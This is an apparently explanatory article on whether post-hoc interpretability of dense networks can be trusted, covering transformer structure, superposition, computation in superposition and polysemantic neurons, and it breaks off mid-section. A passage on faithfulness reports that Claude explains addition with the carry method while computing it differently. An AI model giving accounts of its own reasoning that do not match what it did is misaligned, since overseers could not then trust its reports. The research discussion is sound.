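# Post-hoc interpretability of dense neural networks: superposition, entangled parameters and how far explanations can be trusted

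## What it means to explain a network after training

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network that nobody designed to be explainable arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Researchers study these weights and the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, to find an explanation that a person can follow. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

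A long-standing argument holds that post-hoc explanations of ordinary neural networks are fragile. The argument depends on how these networks store and process information, so we explain that first.

### The transformer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds the update to it. The running total is the residual stream, and it is the only channel through which the layers communicate. Every layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), so that a vector $h$ changes in two steps:

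$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from those scores. Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. (A rescaling step between blocks complicates this slightly.) Barez and colleagues count this additive structure among the main reasons transformers are suited to analysis. It lets researchers ask how much one block contributed to one prediction. The contributions are not independent, though, because each block computes its own from a vector that earlier blocks have changed.

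Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention block has several dozen heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at each earlier position, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors at those positions and adds the result to the residual stream. A head might copy a person's name from the start of a sentence to a position near the end where the model uses it.

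The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the residual stream to a longer vector, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately (one common choice sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back. Each entry after $\sigma$ is a neuron. Its row of $W_1$ determines what it responds to, and its column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. Many newer models use a gated version with the same general layout. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized model, as having 80 layers of 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million in total, and 64 attention heads per layer.

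No designer chose what any of those neurons does. Training starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI says that its engineers design the rules of training and that the specific behaviours emerge from training.

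### Why nobody can read the weights like source code

In a dense network, almost all weights are nonzero, so each neuron, as OpenAI describes it, connects to every neuron in the next layer. In a transformer, neurons connect through the residual stream. Each neuron takes input from every coordinate of the stream and adds to every coordinate.

Engineers also use "dense" and "sparse" to describe how much of a model is active for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that people often call these models sparse because the other experts stay idle, and keep "dense" for models that use all their parameters every time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them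 per token, according to the model card that SemiAnalysis cites. For interpretability, such a model is still dense, because almost every weight inside each expert is nonzero and an expert's parameters are as entangled as those of any other MLP.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model's weights as "neural code" in the form of "enormous, inscrutable matrices of parameters". The comparison is useful mainly for showing why weights are harder to read than ordinary code, and size is only part of the reason. Programmers can find their way around projects with millions of lines because each function has a name and declared inputs and runs only when something calls it, but a weight has none of these properties. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W_1$ is how strongly coordinate $j$ of the residual stream pushes neuron $i$ up or down, and interpreting it requires knowing what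 coordinate $j$ stands for.

A single coordinate of the residual stream usually stands for nothing in particular. We can apply any rotation $R$ to the stream by replacing every vector $h$ with $Rh$, $W_1$ with $W_1R^\top$ and $W_2$ with $RW_2$, then adjusting the other matrices to match, with a small correction for the rescaling step. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, $W_1R^\top R h = W_1 h$, so every neuron's activation and the model's outputs stay the same, even though almost every number in the weight file changes. Barez and colleagues describe this as the residual stream having no privileged basis. The neurons do have one, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately and rotating their activations would change the result. This is why researchers argue about whether single neurons have meanings but hardly ever about whether single coordinates of the stream do.

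Every weight in a dense layer enters the multiplication on every token, whereas most lines of a program do not run on a given input. But a weight can take part in the arithmetic without affecting the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives the standard reasons: a neuron at zero passes nothing on, and weights that respond only to directions absent from the current activations have no effect. So a small part of the network may well determine the output on any one input, but that part changes from one input to the next, and nothing in the weights marks its boundaries.

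In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often a single weight can be explained on its own. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its best rule accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and did so reliably on new samples of text. In two small dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights passed. In two models trained with nearly all weights forced to zero, about 10% and 15% of the remaining nonzero weights passed. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, which is easier to explain than what it does.

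### Post-hoc explanation and interpretability by design

An alternative to explaining a network after training is to build a model that people can understand directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, distinguish post-hoc methods from interpretable models, whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to take in, such as a short list of if-then rules for granting a loan. They prefer interpretable models wherever feasible. Nobody knows how to build a language model this way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Training a transformer with very few nonzero weights, as OpenAI did, is a step towards interpretability by design, but researchers must still work out afterwards what the remaining connections do.

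Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested. In their example, researchers had treated attention, the shares that a head assigns to earlier words, as a built-in explanation of a model's decision, but later studies cast doubt on whether those shares reflected the reasons for it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose faithfulness as the standard for both models designed to be interpretable and models explained after training.

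### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on the distinction because an explanation can easily have one property without the other, and because a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but had nothing to do with the prediction.

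*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a harmless example of a plausible explanation that differs from the computation observed inside the model. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other determines its last digit, and together they yield 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. Checking the output would not expose the mismatch, because the school method also gives 95. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

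The evidence against Claude's account is itself a post-hoc explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges its limits. Even on short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tool. Researchers judged one explanation unfaithful by comparing it with another that they had better reason to trust. Nobody has a complete and certain description of the computation to check both against. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

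Researchers often check instead whether an explanation, treated as a small model, predicts the same outputs as the network. Jacovi and Goldberg show that this practice assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The sum above is a counterexample, since carrying the 1 and combining two parallel paths both give 95. Matching outputs are therefore evidence of faithfulness, but well short of proof. Researchers are not always careful about this. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

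Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose. Showing that a method is imperfect, as the fragility argument does, therefore proves very little without a standard for how good the method needs to be.

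### The main tools

Input attribution methods score each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its influence on the output, often by calculating how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. The resulting heat map shows which parts influenced the output but not how the network used them. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

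To build a probe, a researcher collects a network's activations on inputs with a known property, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Naseem (2026) cautions in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that the network may not use it.

Ablation and patching test whether a network uses a component by intervening on it. In ablation, the researcher removes the component's output or replaces it with something uninformative, then observes what changes. In patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different input. In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

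Learned dictionaries offer an alternative to studying neurons, which may be the wrong parts to look at. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept.

Circuit tracing diagrams how parts of a network influence one another, either for a general ability or for a single prompt. When Anthropic published its method in 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words.

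Parameter decomposition takes apart a network's weights. Braun and colleagues split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

### The fragility argument

With these terms in place, the argument against relying on post-hoc explanations of dense networks runs as follows.

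1. Networks represent more features (properties of the input that they detect and use) than they have units to represent them with. The name for this is superposition.
2. Single units are therefore not meaningful: a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.
3. Circuits, the groups of connections that carry out particular behaviours, share the same weights, so nobody can read a behaviour directly off the weights.
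4. Tools that undo this mixing recover only part of what the network computes.
5. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass the same tests.
6. Safety uses, such as certifying that a model has no hidden aims, need more reliability than this allows.

The conclusion is that post-hoc interpretability of dense networks cannot support the safety claims that people would like to rest on it.

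All six premises have critics. Barez and colleagues write that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons took on several meanings even though the network had enough units. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if premise 1 were false. Premise 2 also faces the most direct challenge. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the entries of a learned dictionary.

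Few researchers would defend interpreting raw weights one at a time, so the dispute over premise 3 is about whether dividing the network into better parts would help. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a reason for doubt. Even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would still have to interact through the narrow residual stream, which forces connections between unrelated ones. Braun and colleagues are more hopeful about splitting up the weights directly. On premise 4, everyone concedes that today's tools are incomplete. Barez and colleagues regard the gaps as open problems rather than fundamental barriers, so on their view the premise describes only the current state of the field.

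The Alignment Forum summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives premise 5 some support. It reports that the paper's stricter tests cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks that most other methods find. But stricter tests that can expose bad explanations might also reduce the number of rival explanations. Premise 6 depends on what an explanation is for. Barez and colleagues describe one group of researchers who pursue monitoring and steering without a full account of the model, and another who insist on a complete causal understanding. For the first group, an explanation with known gaps may be good enough to act on.

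## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The first premise of the fragility argument is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which makes those features interfere with each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can tolerate this interference because it is usually small.

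To see where it comes from, suppose that $m$ features share one activation vector $h$. Feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length 1 and a strength $x_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. The vector $h$ is the sum of all the directions, each scaled by its strength, and the simplest way to read feature $i$ back is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$:

$$h = \sum_j x_j w_j, \qquad w_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

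The last sum is the interference. Every other active feature $j$ shifts the reading of feature $i$ in proportion to the overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular.

### Room in high dimensions

The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a plane that is 0.71, a large overlap. At $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for the residual stream of a smaller language model, it is about 0.016, so two random directions are typically within a degree of perpendicular.

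For a fixed overlap tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is below $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, and $N$ directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions can coexist with no pair overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions, or about seven per dimension. With a tolerance of 0.2, it guarantees about $6\times10^{17}$.

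Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that keeping pairs of directions well apart does not guarantee that sums of them can be recovered. When $k$ features are active at once, the small amounts of interference between them add up like the steps of a random walk. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the total at around $\sqrt{k/d}$ in *The Ball and the Box*.

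Suppose that 4,096 dimensions hold a million features in random directions, and that 100 of them are active at strength 1. The interference in any one reading is then about 0.16. If we count a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, each absent feature has about a 7 in 10,000 chance of being counted by mistake. With about a million absent features, that gives some 700 false ones alongside the 100 real ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes nearly all the false ones but loses about ten of the real ones. So the number of features active together matters more than the supply of directions, which is rarely the problem.

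### What training finds

Geometry permits such an arrangement, but training might never arrive at it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated the data themselves, so they knew what the features were. Each input was a list of $m$ feature strengths, each of them zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into $d$ numbers and then reconstruct it:

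$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ takes the same dot products as above. The bias $b$ shifts each reading up or down, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The loss weights the error on feature $i$ by the feature's importance, $I_i$.

Without the ReLU, the trained network keeps the $d$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are usually active, but as they become sparser, it begins to store extra ones in overlapping directions. In a model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first, followed by the most important ones.

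The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why the ReLU matters. Let $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and both readings are zero. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability $p$. The error is $p$ if one feature is stored and the other ignored, and $2p^2$ if the two share the dimension. At $p = 0.01$, sharing makes the error 50 times smaller. A purely linear readout could not exploit sparsity in this way, because even the best one explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

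Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity in two-feature models and found mostly sharp boundaries, which they describe as a phase change, between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension with the other feature and giving it a dimension of its own. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reports an exact solution to a simplified version of the two-feature case. He reports that some transitions are smooth, and that when both features are important and often active, the network may give them nearly the same direction and confuse them.

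With many equally important features, the directions settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1. The fractions clustered at particular values: 3/4 for features arranged as tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers themselves suspected that this was too elegant to be true of networks in general. Shi and colleagues note that a related toy model with a quadratic objective forms one large shared block where this one forms small polygons and polyhedra.

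### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon consists of five unit-length directions at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The dot product is $\cos 72° = 0.31$ for neighbouring directions and $\cos 144° = -0.81$ for the other pairs. The table gives the reading of each feature, before the bias and the ReLU, for two inputs.

| Feature | Only 0° active | 0° and 144° active |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
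| 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings and leaves a false 0.31 at each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained models compensate by making the directions slightly longer. At length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength comes back as 1 and all the others as 0. Weaker features still come back too low because the same bias applies at every strength. For example, a feature at 0.5 comes back as 0.28.

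When the features at 0° and 144° are both active, each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them, at 72°, reads 0.62. After the adjustment for length and bias, the network outputs zero for both present features and 0.45 for the absent one. No readout could recover which features were present, because the two directions add up to 0.62 times the direction at 72°, giving the same activation vector that the 72° feature would produce by itself at strength 0.62.

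Five of the ten possible pairs fail like this. The other five are pairs of neighbours. When both neighbours are active, each reads 1.31 and no absent feature appears to be active.

Training leaves the bad pairs in place because their features are rarely active together. The loss is an average over inputs, so such rare clashes add almost nothing to it. If each feature is active independently on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and two or more on about 2.3%. If each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 0.1%. Making the features five times rarer therefore makes clashes more than twenty times rarer.

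Training also influences which features interfere with each other. In experiments with related features, Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never occur together get directions that interfere. This uses space sensibly on the training data, but it means the worst errors fall on combinations of features that the training data did not contain. Ordinary test data comes from the same source, so it will rarely contain those combinations either.

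Someone looking for such inputs could find them much more often than by chance. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with small perturbations of the input, a tenth of its average size, that pushed on many overlapping directions at once. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other explanations exist.

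### Compressed sensing

Mathematicians had studied a very similar problem under the name of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the list is zero. By its classical result, roughly

$$d \approx C\,k\log(m/k)$$

measurements are enough to recover any list of $m$ numbers with at most $k$ nonzero entries, where $C$ is a constant. The recovery is exact, and the method is to search among all the lists that would have produced the measurements for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

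The guarantee holds only if the measurement matrix $W$ sends different sparse lists to different outputs. The difference between two lists with $k$ nonzero entries each has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $W$ must not send any nonzero list that sparse to zero. The pentagon breaks this rule at $k = 2$, because it sends the list $(1, -0.62, 1, 0, 0)$ to zero. The usual guarantees require a somewhat stronger condition, that $W$ roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list. Suitable random matrices do this once $d$ is large enough.

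A neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and apply a simple function to it, whereas an engineer can use a search algorithm to recover the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate the claim that features enter the activations as directions from the claim that a fixed dot product can read each of them out again. Researchers often treat the two as one. The paper proves that the second claim requires $d$ to grow almost as fast as $k^2$, and that about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough.

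To keep the worst possible interference from $k$ active features below $\varepsilon$, it suffices to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. By the count of directions given earlier, fitting $m$ directions with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to $(k/\varepsilon)^2\log m$, which explains the square. The proof also shows that no arrangement does much better, and that applying a bias and a threshold after the dot product hardly helps.

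For a million features with 100 active, and ignoring the constants, the search method needs about 900 dimensions and the dot products about 140,000. A language model's residual stream has several thousand. Such a model could still have a million features, because the 140,000 figure is for the worst-case set of 100 features, and a typical set interferes far less. But a network of that width with 100 active features would have to misread some combinations or use several steps of computation to read them.

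Garg and colleagues also point out that, contrary to the common picture, the directions that represent features in superposition need not be nearly perpendicular. The direction that represents a feature can be quite different from the direction used to read it. The direction that represents "cat" can therefore overlap heavily with the one that represents "happy", provided that the direction used to read "cat" is close to perpendicular to the one that represents "happy".

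The claim that a network can store exponentially many features assumes that the number of active features stays fixed as the total grows. Elhage and colleagues observe that if each feature is instead active on a fixed fraction $p$ of inputs, the number of active features $k$ grows with the total $m$, and is about $pm$. The compressed-sensing condition then limits $m$ to roughly $d/(p\log(1/p))$, which is only proportional to $d$. For features active on one input in a thousand, that is about 145 per dimension, again ignoring constants, which is still many but far fewer than $6\times10^{17}$.

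### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to reproduce its input, but a layer of a real network has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a question in French" from "a question" and "French". A layer computes in superposition when it computes more of these new features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. A network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would serve 20 features. When they trained 40 neurons on 100 sparse features, the features shared neurons and the network handled more than 20. In a smaller model, they traced one way a neuron can be shared. The neuron responds to feature $a$ with weight 2 and to feature $b$ with weight −½, and its output weights are ½ for $a$ and 2 for $b$. When $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the neuron's value is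 2. It adds a correct 1 to the output for $a$, but also adds 4 to the output for $b$, which should be 0. A second neuron pushes the output for $b$ far below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0. When $b$ is −1 and $a$ is 0, the first neuron adds a correct 1 to the output for $b$ and an error of only ¼ to the output for $a$.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how far such sharing can go. Their main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair among $m$ on-off features. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, which requires almost 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

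Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires only when at least two features in its subset are active. The average of the neurons connected to both $i$ and $j$ computes the AND of those two features, though no single neuron does. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. If only $i$ is active, a neuron fires only if its subset contains another active feature, which is uncommon when few features are active.

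When the input features are themselves in superposition, a single layer of this kind needs a number of neurons that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ to compute about $m^2/2$ functions. Stacking layers is harder, because each one adds error to what it passes on. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers between steps, which raises the required width to about $m^{2/3}$. These results describe growth for very large $m$ and don't predict the width needed at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for a million features, one logarithmic factor is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ in the simplest version, where the inputs are not in superposition.

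The errors in these readings also tend to occur together. Li and colleagues studied a layer that reads all the pairwise ANDs from one stored vector, with a separate output unit for each pair. When active features are extremely sparse, the layer needs twice as many dimensions to make the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero as it does to make every output correct with high probability. This is because all the outputs depend on the same underlying readings, so most inputs produce no errors and a few produce many at once.

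Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. This is a warning for interpretability, because a probe could detect "a question in French" in a model that never uses the combination. They suggest that this result may explain why researchers have been able to probe language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts.

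Adler and Shavit (2024, revised 2026), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, whereas the limit on merely representing features is exponential. Suppose that a layer must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. There are at least $m'!$ such lists, so specifying one takes about $m'\log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, each holding a few bits, so $n^2$ must be at least on the order of $m'\log m'$, which gives the limit. They also construct networks that come close to this limit, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, and make no errors as long as few inputs are active.

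Shi and colleagues explain that the construction of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with the bound, even though it computes $m^2/2$ functions with only about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. The bound applies to an architecture that can take on any task in a large family, whereas computing all the pairs is one fixed task. A network specialised for one task may be smaller than the bound requires.

The limit does little to make interpretability easier. Llama-3.1-70B has 28,672 neurons in each layer, so $n^2/\log n$, ignoring constants, is still tens of millions of features per layer.

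Constructions and bounds don't show whether ordinary training produces networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. For a while, the best-known evidence that it does was a toy model called compressed computation, which Braun, Bushnaq and others introduced in 2025. The model has 50 neurons and is trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 0.083 per feature, and the trained model's loss was lower.

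Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The model stores its inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions and carries them past the neurons on a residual connection, which mixes the inputs a little. Training such a model is mathematically the same as training a plain layer of neurons to output

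$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small mixing terms. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage vanished. A model already trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued the training without it. Up to a point, more mixing meant a lower loss. The neurons were apparently earning their extra score by fitting $M$, though a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone did not fully match the trained model.

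The senior researcher on that paper later co-wrote *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which partly revives the case for computation in superposition. It removes the residual connection and changes the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½. Under the fourth power it adds four times as much, so ignoring half of the features is penalized more heavily. Without the residual connection, the network trained on squared error still learned 50 features and ignored the other 50. With every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well.

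They then worked out how the fourth-power network works. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving the activations caused by the first feature onto the second feature's neurons made the network output the second feature. The network's loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the features. Training can therefore find computation in superposition, at least for one layer and one simple function. Whether it does depends on the loss, and language models are trained on neither of these losses.

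### From toy models to large ones

The toy models show that superposition is possible, because the experimenters know the true features and can check directly that the network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the basic results of Elhage and colleagues. The toy models also indicate that superposition should be expected when features are sparse, useful features outnumber dimensions, and a nonlinearity can filter out small errors.

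Large language models may not meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues, whose data had sparsity built in, wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which first motivated the hypothesis, but this has other possible causes. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to both features even though the two directions don't overlap.

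Some evidence comes from language models themselves. Shi and colleagues describe work on how a model's loss falls as its width $d$ grows. A toy model with strong superposition predicts that the loss is proportional to $1/d$, and a fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The analysis covered only the model's last matrix, with individual tokens as the features. Overlap is unavoidable there because around a hundred thousand tokens have to share a few thousand dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about concepts in the middle layers.

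Hänni and colleagues cite another indirect sign, though they call it weak evidence. In GPT-2, an early language model, small changes to the activations barely affect the output, as one would expect if later layers were correcting errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments on large language models that point to error correction for specific features. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, because these can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues could find no direct test of this prediction.

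Demonstrating superposition directly would require a list of more features than the layer has dimensions, and proof that each feature can be read from the activations. In a toy model, the experimenter writes this list before training. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the usual tool for producing one, the sparse autoencoder, is built on the assumption that the features are in superposition.

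## Polysemantic neurons: are single units unreadable?

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and later proposed superposition to explain them. Premise 2 of the fragility argument rests on this observation. If a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, then labelling neurons one by one will not explain the network. For years most interpretability researchers accepted this conclusion and looked for other units to study. Since late 2025, several groups have challenged it with new experiments.

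### One observation, several explanations

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several things. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has more neurons than features, in at least three ways.

The features may have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons, like the two features at 45° to the neurons' axes in the previous section. The nonlinearity gives training a reason to line them up, but much of the benefit comes from inputs on which both features are active. Two features that each appear on 1% of inputs appear together, if they are independent, on only 0.01%. Some computations even require mixing. A layer can multiply two numbers by using the identity

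$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

because a few neurons can approximate each square. Those neurons respond to $x+y$ or $x-y$, and therefore to both $x$ and $y$. A researcher who varied one input at a time would seem to have found neurons with two unrelated jobs, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

Alternatively, the network may represent some features by the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, so that the same direction means different things at different strengths. In InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, rescaling one layer's activations changes what later layers detect, which is some evidence for this.

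The third possibility is that the network memorises items with an arbitrary code. Twenty on-off neurons can give each of a million items its own pattern, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Each neuron would be active for about half the items, and those items would have nothing in common. The neuron would therefore have no meaning on its own, like the third digit of a phone number. Training is unlikely to produce a purely arbitrary code, but a network that has to memorise many unrelated facts might come closer to one.

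A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer does not recognise the single concept it responds to. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would be puzzled by a neuron that responded both to heating a gas and to mixing two gases, because they would not know that both increase entropy.

The remedy for a neuron that seems polysemantic depends on the cause. If the features are perpendicular but not aligned with individual neurons, rotating the activations will separate them. No rotation can separate features in superposition, because there are more of them than dimensions. If the code is arbitrary, there is nothing to separate. If the neuron represents an unfamiliar concept, it only needs a better label.

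### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI, argued that such neurons were a serious obstacle to interpretability and described a circuit that seemed to show how they arise. A neuron in one layer detected cars, and in the next layer its signal appeared to spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and his colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. They called this superposition.

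In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on language models. Each probe could use only $k$ neurons, and they varied $k$ to see how many neurons it took to detect a given feature. Many of the models' neurons also turned out to be polysemantic, and small groups of them could detect a feature cleanly where single neurons could not.

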